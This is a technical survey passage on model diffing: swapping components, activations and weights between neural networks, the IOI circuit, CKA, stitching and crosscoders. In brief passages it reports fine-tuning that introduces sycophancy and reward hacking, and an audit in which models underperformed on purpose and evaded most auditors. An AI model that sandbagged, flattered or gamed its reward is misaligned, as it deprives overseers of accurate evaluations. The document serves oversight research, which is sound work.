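# Locating differences between two neural networks when the change is distributed or compensated

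## What it means to locate a difference between two models

Developers usually train a base language model on a very large body of text, then train it further so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests or writes in a certain style. This further training is called fine-tuning, or post-training when the aim is a general assistant, and it changes how the model behaves. Model diffing is the study of what changed between a network before and after such training, and localisation is the part of it that tries to identify the pieces of the network that account for the change.

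People compare models mainly because further training can introduce behaviour that nobody wanted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task) among the behaviours that arise during fine-tuning. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that comparing the two versions might have flagged the change before release. Ordinary evaluations cover only the risks that their designers thought of. Questioning a model in the hope of finding hidden behaviour also works poorly. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which underperformed on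 purpose, and classified only one of the five correctly.

The name "model diffing" comes from software, where a "diff" tool shows a programmer only the lines that changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of doing the same for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018. By 2026 the term covers both methods that read a network's internals and methods that use only its outputs. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, learn one dictionary of internal patterns for both models and pick out the patterns that changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, instead have a language model describe how the two models' behaviour differs. Kocher and colleagues take ordinary web text, subtract the base model's scores for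 each possible next word from the fine-tuned model's, and count which words gain most often. A second version of their method groups the gaining words that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model that had learned invented facts about cake baking and about code comments, words like "Cake" and "culinary" led one group, and another contained "Script" and "Code".

We can learn a good deal about the training data from that result, but nothing about which parts of the network carry the new knowledge. Localisation means identifying those parts.

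### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer changes it twice, both times by addition. First the layer's attention heads read from the current and earlier positions and add what they computed, which carries information from one position to another. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, adds its own output. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,j}$ for head $j$ of that layer and $m_\ell$ for its MLP:

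$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell,j}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + m_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Unrolled over all $L$ layers, the final vector is the input embedding plus everything that any head or MLP wrote along the way:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j a_{\ell,j}(h_{\ell-1}) + m_\ell(h'_\ell)\Big)$$

A fixed matrix then turns $h_L$ into one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token. (The formulas leave out a normalisation step, which for any one input amounts roughly to rescaling by a single number.)

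Here, a component is any named part of the network: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron inside an MLP, or a weight matrix. Because the components add, a researcher can split a logit into the share that each one contributed directly. But each term in the sum also depends on the outputs of earlier components, so removing a head in layer 3 removes its own term and may also change the terms of every later layer. Most of the difficulty in locating a behaviour comes from these indirect changes.

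### Removing and swapping

Researchers find out what a component does by intervening on it and observing the model's output. Ablation removes the component's contribution. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with that average, which removes only the variation between inputs. A third option is to replace the component's output with its output on a different input.

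That last option is a case of activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with a pair of prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the intermediate values it computes. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch can identify components that handle the landmark, but not those that register, for example, that the sentence is in English. The components a patch can identify therefore depend on the contrast the researcher chose, and the finding holds only for prompts of that kind.

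The same operation works between two models, with the input held fixed and the replacement taken from the other model. Denoising puts a component from the model that shows the behaviour into the one that lacks it, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a component from the model that lacks the behaviour into the one that shows it, which tests whether the behaviour persists without the original component. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric. The results differ most clearly when several components can do the same job.

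Swapping a component between two models presupposes that it has a counterpart in the other model. Counterparts are easy to identify in a same-lineage pair, where one model was produced by further training the other. The fifth head of the eighth layer in a fine-tuned model started out as the same head in the base model, so the components correspond by position. Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights very little. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites work from 2020 and 2021 that found this.

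### The task, stated formally

Let $M_0$ be the model that lacks a behaviour and $M_1$ the model that shows it. Let $F(M)$ be a score for the behaviour, averaged over a set of inputs: how often the model refuses, for instance, or how far the logit of one answer exceeds that of another. The gap to explain is $G = F(M_1) - F(M_0)$. For a set $S$ of components, write $M_0^{S \leftarrow 1}$ for the first model with the components in $S$ taken from the second. The fraction of the gap that the swap restores is

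$$R(S) = \frac{F(M_0^{S \leftarrow 1}) - F(M_0)}{G}$$

Localisation is the search for the smallest set $S$ for which $R(S)$ is close to 1. One can also define it in the noising direction, as the search for the smallest set whose replacement in $M_1$ eliminates the gap.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this setting with a base model and a specialised version of the same architecture. They swap a component's weights and compute the fraction for each input before averaging. They use an internal score, the similarity between the model's residual stream at a chosen layer and a direction that represents "following the instruction", because scores on single output tokens are too narrow for long free-form answers. They do not assume that the two models differ only in the behaviour under study, an assumption few real pairs would satisfy. A high $R(S)$ accounts for the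 gap in this score but may leave other differences between the models unexplained.

The effects of components do not add up, for the reason given above, so we cannot find the smallest set by measuring $R$ for each component alone, sorting, and taking from the top. Trying every set is also infeasible. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads, which makes about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. In practice, researchers test components one at a time or test sets proposed by a method that needs less compute. As Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge, they usually claim only that the set they found suffices, not that it is the smallest.

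### A worked example: indirect object identification

Researchers have tested many of these methods on one small task in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and scored it by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because a single token shows whether the model succeeded, and partly because new findings can be checked against earlier work on the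 mechanism.

IOI involves one model, so the comparison is between two inputs, or between the intact model and a damaged copy. Its use here is that the cast of components is known. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components that together carry out a task, with 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, some heads early in the chain detect that "John" occurs twice. A group called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) passes this on to heads in the last few layers and steers them away from the repeated name. Three kinds of head near the output matter for what follows:

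- Name mover heads look back from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it into the output. There are three, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). As a check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
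- Negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also look at names but write the opposite, which lowers the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from paying too heavily for confident mistakes.
- Backup name mover heads, eight of them, do not normally move the right name to the output. They take on that role when a researcher knocks out the regular name movers.

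Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all the name movers together to check that they hadn't missed any copies, and found other heads performing the same function.

### Four ways the search fails

The most obvious obstacle to locating a difference is that the two models may have no matching components. $R(S)$ is undefined if the second model has no counterpart to the head being replaced, and there is no obvious way to pair components across models with different numbers of layers and heads. Lindsey and colleagues note that for significantly different models, one may not even know which layers to compare. Anthropic's tool compares unrelated models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, by learning a common dictionary of internal patterns (a crosscoder), but it returns patterns that only one model has rather than a list of heads.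 A shared lineage makes the matching problem much smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Barez and colleagues report that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm itself persists, so a head in the same position may no longer perform the same function.

Redundancy also makes components hard to find. When two components can each do the same job, removing either one changes little, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The IOI backup heads are the standard example. Barez and colleagues expect the problem to be general, since transformers usually have more capacity than they need and can hold the same information in many places. A set that contains only one of the two components may still restore the whole gap, so a good $R(S)$ does not show that the set is complete. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter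 test, called completeness. If any subset $K$ of the proposed circuit $C$ is removed from both the circuit and the full model $M$, the two should still perform alike, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stays small. A circuit that leaves out a backup fails because, for some $K$, the full model keeps working and the circuit does not. The test is hard to run in full because it covers every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added component.

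A difference can also be spread so thinly that no small set of components recovers most of the gap. Suppose that a thousand components each restore a tenth of a percent of the gap, and that their effects add. Each effect alone would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between prompts. The smallest set that recovers 90% of the gap would contain 900 components, which is too many to be a useful location. It is plausible that networks sometimes work like this. When Lindsey and colleagues learned a single dictionary of patterns for all the layers of an 18-layer model, most patterns peaked in one layer, but many kept substantial strength across most of the network. This evidence is only suggestive because, as they point out, one layer could produce a pattern that later layers merely amplify.

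Finally, locating a difference may not show a researcher where to edit the model or explain what changed. Sun and colleagues stress that a component may look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, while the capability sits in weights elsewhere. For example, the name movers write the answer, so any error in the choice of name appears at their output. But the S-inhibition heads strongly influence which name they copy, so a repair to the name movers' own weights could miss the fault. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give control over the behaviour. Identifying a component also does not explain what it computes or how training changed it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) raises the possibility that, for models trained to reason at length, the base model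 already has the mechanisms and further training mostly teaches it when to use them. The components that do the reasoning would then be much the same in both models, and a researcher who had found them would still need to find out what activates them.

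## Checking whether two models have matching components

"Head 7 in layer 5" refers to the same component in both models of a same-lineage pair because they started from the same weights. If two networks started from different random weights, the number 7 only indicates the order in which the heads are stored. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order doesn't affect the sum, so the head that performs a given function could have had any other index in that layer.

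### Two neurons in a different order

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the problem. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input $x$ by a weight and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two results. Take network A, and a network B that has the same neurons in the opposite order:

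$$y_A = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y_B = 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$$

Both networks turn an input of 1 into 2 and an input of −2 into 6, and they agree on every other input too. But their weights differ at every position. The input weights go from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the output weights from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The four differences form a vector of length $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, which is longer than the vector of all of A's weights, at $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$.

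Swapping neurons goes wrong in the same way. If we replace A's first neuron, including both its weights, with B's first neuron, the result is $6\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The output for an input of 1 falls from 2 to 0, and the output for −2 doubles to 12. A researcher who treated this swap as a cross-model patch would wrongly conclude that the first neuron accounts for a large difference between the networks, even though they compute the same function.

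Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write out the general rule. Let a layer compute $\sigma(Wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, let $V$ be the weights of the next layer, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Reordering the neurons before $\sigma$ or after it gives the same result, and $P^\top$ undoes $P$. So the weights $W' = PW$, $b' = Pb$ and $V' = VP^\top$ leave the output as it was:

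$$V'\sigma(W'x+b') = VP^\top P\,\sigma(Wx+b) = V\sigma(Wx+b)$$

A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such reorderings, which is 2 for our toy network, about 3.6 million for ten neurons and roughly $10^{1166}$ for 512. Ainsworth and colleagues count $10^{3498}$ equivalent versions of a network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with perhaps $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. The random seed alone determines which version a training run reaches.

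### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has even more freedom. Heads and MLPs read from it and write to it through weight matrices, and nothing applies a nonlinear function to its coordinates one at a time. Let $Q$ be a rotation, and let every component write $Qv$ where it used to write $v$. If every reading matrix $W$ becomes $WQ^\top$, each component receives exactly what it received before, because $(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh$. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the general form of this argument: one can transform a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and put the inverse into the next weights without changing the output. Rotations are the relevant case for the residual stream because many transformers normalise it by dividing by its length, which a rotation preserves. (The per-coordinate scaling that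 usually follows can move into the reading matrices.)

There are infinitely many rotations, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 300 in one network to correspond to coordinate 300 in another. MLP neurons can be reordered but not freely rotated. For example, rotating the two hidden values of our toy network by 45 degrees before the ReLU would change the function. Copying a head between independently trained networks runs into both the ordering and the rotation problem. It may be the wrong head, and even the right one would read and write along directions that the other network uses for something else.

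### Matching neuron to neuron

The obvious way to handle a permutation is to find it and undo it. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Convergent Learning* on four image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers recorded every neuron's activations over the validation images and computed its correlation with every neuron in the same layer of another network. They paired the neurons under two rules. The lenient rule matched each neuron with the one it correlated with most, even if several neurons shared a partner. The strict rule required a one-to-one pairing and maximised the total correlation.

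Even under the lenient rule, correlations in the first layer ran from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Many neurons had an almost perfect counterpart and some had none. Matching worked best in the first and fifth convolutional layers and less well in between. Where the two rules disagreed, the strict one often gave much worse pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to cover the varieties of human faces and another five, so the sixth gets paired with something almost unrelated. A forced matching gives every neuron a partner, so a pair is evidence of correspondence only if the match is strong. Li and colleagues also found that groups of neurons in different networks tend to span the same small subspaces, even though the individual neurons differ.

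Correlation assumes that neurons that respond to the same inputs do the same job. Ainsworth and colleagues add a test of whether the matched weights work together. They look for one permutation per layer after which the two networks can be averaged, and they measure success by the loss barrier. With $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ for the two sets of weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, this is

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big)$$

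where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. In the toy example, averaging A and B without matching them gives $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which returns 0 for an input of −2 where both parents return 6. After we put B's neurons back in A's order, the average is simply A.

*Git Re-Basin* offers three ways to find the permutations. The first works layer by layer, choosing the reordering that brings the two models' activations closest together, which is a standard assignment problem with fast exact solutions. The second compares the weights and needs no data, but reordering one layer changes the next layer's weights, so the permutations can't be chosen independently. Finding the best joint answer is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so the algorithm improves one layer's permutation at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The third trains the permutations to lower the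 loss of the averaged network. It takes the most computation and gave the best results by a fairly small margin.

The barrier fell to zero for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and for two wide ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It fell by 67% on ImageNet, and networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10 kept a clear barrier. A zero barrier is good evidence that two networks are close to being reordered copies of each other, though an averaged network might perform well despite a few wrongly matched pairs. A remaining barrier proves very little because, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, nobody can search all the permutations, and the algorithm may have missed a good one. They also suspect that thin networks differ by something other than a permutation.

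### Comparing whole layers

If individual neurons won't match, one can compare layers as wholes. The most widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Let $X$ hold one layer's activations, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each neuron, let $Y$ hold the other layer's activations on the same inputs, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

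$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when inputs that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. Reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling either layer leaves it unchanged, and the two layers can have different widths.

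Kornblith and colleagues tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on ten copies of a ten-layer image network trained from different seeds. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, an older statistic that is unchanged by nearly any linear transformation. They also proved that a score unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are input examples, because it gives all such layers the same value.

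CKA can match layers between models, but its absolute value is hard to interpret. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that it rises with width even when two representations are unrelated. For two independent sets of Gaussian noise with $d$ neurons each and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, so a thousand neurons and a thousand inputs give a similarity of about one half. Reporting the highest score across layer pairs inflates the result further, and deeper models have more pairs to search. They correct for this by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs, recomputing the score, and counting only similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled run must take the same maximum.

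The score can also be far too low. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected CKA score for two networks that represent the same $f$ features in $d$ neurons along independent random directions. The score is roughly $d/f$ when $d$ is much smaller than $f$. Two networks with ten thousand shared features in a thousand neurons would score about 0.09, well below the 0.5 that pure noise can reach in the calculation above. In the paper's simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features could outscore more compressed pairs that shared all of them. Real networks may encode features in related ways, which would weaken the effect. When Liu and colleagues recovered the features with a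 trained decoder before comparing them, the similarity returned to nearly 1, provided that each input activated few enough features to make recovery possible.

Model stitching replaces the score with a working test. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, take the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freeze both, and train a small layer $s$ between them, usually a linear map. The stitching penalty at layer $\ell$ is the loss of the best such hybrid minus the loss of A by itself:

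$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\leq \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

The connecting layer has to be weak, or it could learn the task instead of translating between the networks. In a test of this, stitching in an untrained network greatly increased the error, especially at later layers. Stitching together networks that differed only in their seed added at most about 3 percentage points of error. Stitching networks trained with labels to networks trained without them added at most about 5 points, while their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

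Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that stitching can also succeed between layers that shouldn't match. In small ResNets, a late layer of one network could feed a much earlier layer of another, and the hybrid still reached high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer produces some other input that happens to lead to the right answer. A low penalty therefore shows that the upper network can use what the lower one computed, but not that the two layers represent the same things. It also can't identify a head or neuron in one network as the counterpart of one in the other.

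### Learning a shared dictionary

A crosscoder matches features instead of components. It learns a list of features, each with one activation strength per token and two directions, one in each model's activation space. Given activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ at the same point in a text, it computes a vector of strengths $f$ from both, sets all but the largest strengths to zero, and tries to rebuild each model's activations:

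$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x^A - \sum_i f_i\,d_i^A\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_i f_i\,d_i^B\Big\rVert^2$$

Each pair $(d_i^A, d_i^B)$ matches a direction in model A to one in model B. The crosscoder learns a separate direction for each model, so the models can differ in neuron order, residual stream rotation and width. To find features that belong to one model, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions using the ratio $\lVert d_i^A\rVert / (\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert)$. A ratio near 1 suggests a feature of model A only, while a ratio near 1/2 suggests a shared feature.

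Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that this objective favours shared features over those that distinguish the models, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations lowers both terms of the loss. When they trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most tilted towards Llama averaged only 0.89 on the length ratio. Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the features in advance into those for A, those for B and those shared by both. A feature assigned to A has no direction in B, so it cannot help to rebuild B's activations, and training does not push it towards being shared.

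The first test of the design used synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% belonged to each model alone. The design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the ordinary crosscoder, most clearly when the dictionary was too small to hold all the concepts, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. The experiments on real models used middle-layer activations on 100 million aligned token pairs, half from web text and half from chats, with 5% of the features reserved for the exclusive parts. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the activations had to be paired over matching stretches of text.

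In real models, the truly exclusive features aren't known in advance, so Jiralerspong and Bricken built a check that bypasses the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer a supposedly exclusive feature. They then steered both models by adding the feature's direction to the activations during text generation, and a language model rated how similar the resulting behaviour was. The exclusivity score runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. Scores for the dedicated features clustered towards 5, while many of the ordinary crosscoder's supposedly exclusive features scored 1. The two designs scored almost the same on shared features.

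In Qwen, the researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it replaced Qwen's usual refusal with a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Both features scored 5, and across 30 prompts each shifted its own model and had almost no effect on the other. In a second comparison, of GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright, which they had not been looking for. Strengthening it enough made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, but this is weak as a replication because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

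Most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and verifying every candidate separately. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. A feature can also be exclusive to one model even if the other has the same information. Llama may well encode what alignment with the Party would sound like without having a single direction for it. In early trials, the method worked poorly on pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder is a variant for such pairs.

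### How much independently trained networks share

These methods would be easier to interpret if we knew how alike two networks usually are. In 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposed that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow, even across images and text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with their shuffled baseline, and most of the convergence in global scores like CKA disappeared. The networks still converged on which inputs lie closest to a given input, but not on how far away those inputs are. The correction removes the inflation from width and search but not the deflation that Liu and colleagues describe, so two models could still share many features and score low.

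The evidence for sharing is weaker at the level of components. Kornblith and colleagues mention work from 2018 that searched two networks for groups of neurons that could reconstruct each other and found only very small groups in the intermediate layers. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that differences between recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, cluster by architecture when measured by CKA on all three tasks it studied. Learned dictionaries add some instability. Barez and colleagues list features that change with the training seed among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, the single-model relatives of crosscoders.

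Two networks can even agree on every answer and reach it by different algorithms. Researchers have described two for addition modulo $p$ (adding hours on a clock face is the case $p = 12$), and they call them the clock and the pizza. Both place each number $a$ on a circle at an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/p$, for some whole number $k$. The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates in order to add the angles, using identities such as $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$. The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two points:

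$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The direction of this midpoint gives half the summed angle, up to sign, which is enough to determine the answer. The midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so the signal is weaker for those pairs, and the network needs more circles with other values of $k$ to compensate. The clock's signal is equally strong for every pair. No matching method, however good, would find a counterpart to the clock's multiplication step in a pizza network.

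### Which comparisons are legitimate

If two models share a lineage, a researcher can subtract their weights and swap activations or weights by position. Weight patching depends on this match between positions. The loss at the midpoint between their weights is still worth checking. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that networks with the same starting weights and a shared early stretch of training have a straight path of low loss between them, but Ainsworth and colleagues cite exceptions among fine-tuned models. A high loss barrier at the midpoint is a reason to distrust comparisons by position. Even when the barrier is low and these comparisons are reasonable, a head may have changed its function during training.

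If two networks share an architecture but were trained from different seeds, their components can't be matched by position, even when the shapes are identical. Layers can be compared by CKA with a shuffled baseline, or by stitching with an untrained network and layers of the wrong depth as controls. Individual neurons can be matched if the match is strong on inputs not used to find it, and neurons without a good partner should stay unmatched. Swapping a transformer head also requires aligning the two residual streams first, so any effect of the swap depends partly on the quality of the alignment. It is usually safer to locate the behaviour in each network separately and compare what the components do.

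$R(S)$ is undefined for heads and neurons when the two models have different architectures. Researchers can always compare outputs, calibrated layer similarities and crosscoder features. A feature that a crosscoder assigns to only one model is a credible difference if steering it changes that model's behaviour, a separately trained map fails to transfer the effect to the other model, and the feature reappears when the crosscoder is retrained from a new seed. Researchers can then look for the components that write the feature, but only in the model that has it.

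## Swapping activations or weights between the models

When two models share a lineage, a researcher can exchange two things between matching components: the output that a component computes on a given input, or the weights that compute it. These swaps test different things, because a component's output depends both on its weights and on what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. Let $g(W,h)$ be the output of a component with weights $W$ on an incoming state $h$, with the subscript 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. The difference between the two outputs splits into two parts:

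$$g(W_1,h_1)-g(W_0,h_0)=\underbrace{g(W_1,h_0)-g(W_0,h_0)}_{\text{changed weights}}+\underbrace{g(W_1,h_1)-g(W_1,h_0)}_{\text{changed input}}$$

An activation swap inserts both parts into the base model. A weight swap inserts only the part that comes from the component's own weights.

Suppose a model has two components in a chain, where the first multiplies the input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so an input of 1 gives 10. If fine-tuning changes only the first multiplier, from 2 to 4, the tuned model gives 20. Copying the second component's activation from the tuned model into the base model raises the base model's output to 20, even though fine-tuning didn't change that component's weights. Copying the second component's weights leaves the output at 10, while copying the first component's weights raises it to 20.

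If fine-tuning also changes the second multiplier, from 5 to 10, the tuned model gives 40 and the gap is 30. Copying either component's weights alone gives 20, which restores a third of the gap. The last third is an interaction that appears only when both changes are present, so we can't assign it to either component.

### Activation swaps on groups of heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which swaps activations between models. They used it to explain why training on arithmetic made a model better at recalling which object was in which box. Each prompt listed seven boxes with one object in each, and the model had to say what a particular box contained. Meta's Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned only on arithmetic, were right 82%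 of the time.

The base model has a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups that work in sequence. Structure Reader heads gather information about each part of the list, and Position Detector heads use it to determine the right object's position in the list. Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the end of the prompt, where Value Fetcher heads use it to look up the object. Mean-ablating all heads except these 72 in the tuned models preserved 88% to 89% of their accuracy, so fine-tuning had largely preserved the mechanism. Separate searches in the two tuned models found larger circuits of 175 heads.

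The researchers then patched one group of heads at a time from a tuned model into Llama-7B. Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' full accuracy, and patching the Position Transmitters also raised its accuracy substantially. The base model's later layers could evidently use the tuned model's activations without translation.

This result shows that the Value Fetchers' outputs contain the improvement, but not that training changed the Value Fetchers. Like the name movers in GPT-2 small, they come last in their circuit, so their outputs would improve if earlier heads supplied better position information. The gain from the Position Transmitters suggests that at least some of the improvement begins earlier. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes partly from the additional heads and partly from better encoding in the shared ones. Swapping the heads'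 weights would help separate these explanations.

### Swapping the whole residual state

Some researchers replace the entire residual state after a layer, at every token position. A swap after layer $\ell$ imports the work of all the layers up to that point, so the patched model is a hybrid, with the first $\ell$ layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that this is the same as model stitching without a connecting layer:

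$$M_0^{\,h_\ell\leftarrow 1}(x)=M_{0,>\ell}\big(M_{1,\leq\ell}(x)\big)$$

Whatever fine-tuning changed, such a swap must restore almost none of the gap right after the embedding and almost all of it after the last layer. Differences between the two models' embeddings and final output matrices can cause small deviations. Laubrock checked both positions by measuring how well a model's answers separate two classes of text. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid scored within 0.05 of the corresponding unmodified model.

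Suppose training changed only layer 3 of a 16-layer model. A swap after layer 1 or 2 has no effect, while a swap after any layer from 3 to 16 fully restores the tuned model's behavior. A high value at layer 8 would therefore not indicate whether layer 8 changed. The increase from one layer to the next, $R(\ell)-R(\ell-1)$, is more informative because it measures what the hybrid gains when layer $\ell$ also comes from the tuned model.

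Even that increase depends on the surrounding layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) examines this dependence for late layers. Let $F_{ij}$ be the score of a hybrid with its earlier layers from model $i$ and its later layers from model $j$. The change in the later layers is worth $F_{01}-F_{00}$ after the base model's earlier layers and $F_{11}-F_{10}$ after the tuned model's. The interaction is the difference between the two:

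$$C=(F_{11}-F_{10})-(F_{01}-F_{00})$$

In the example with two multipliers, changing the second component adds 10 to the output when the first component is old and 20 when it is new, so the interaction is $C=10$. The paper reports a positive interaction in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models it covers, which range from 4 to 32 billion parameters. In these models, late-layer changes work better with the earlier layers they were trained with. The paper therefore recommends reporting the effect of any late-layer replacement with both versions of the earlier layers.

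Hybrids can also behave like neither parent. A swap may restore more than 100% of a gap or less than 0%, and it may damage the model. To check for damage, Laubrock measured how well each hybrid still predicted ordinary text and ran a control task on which the two parents performed alike.

### The claim that alignment is in one layer

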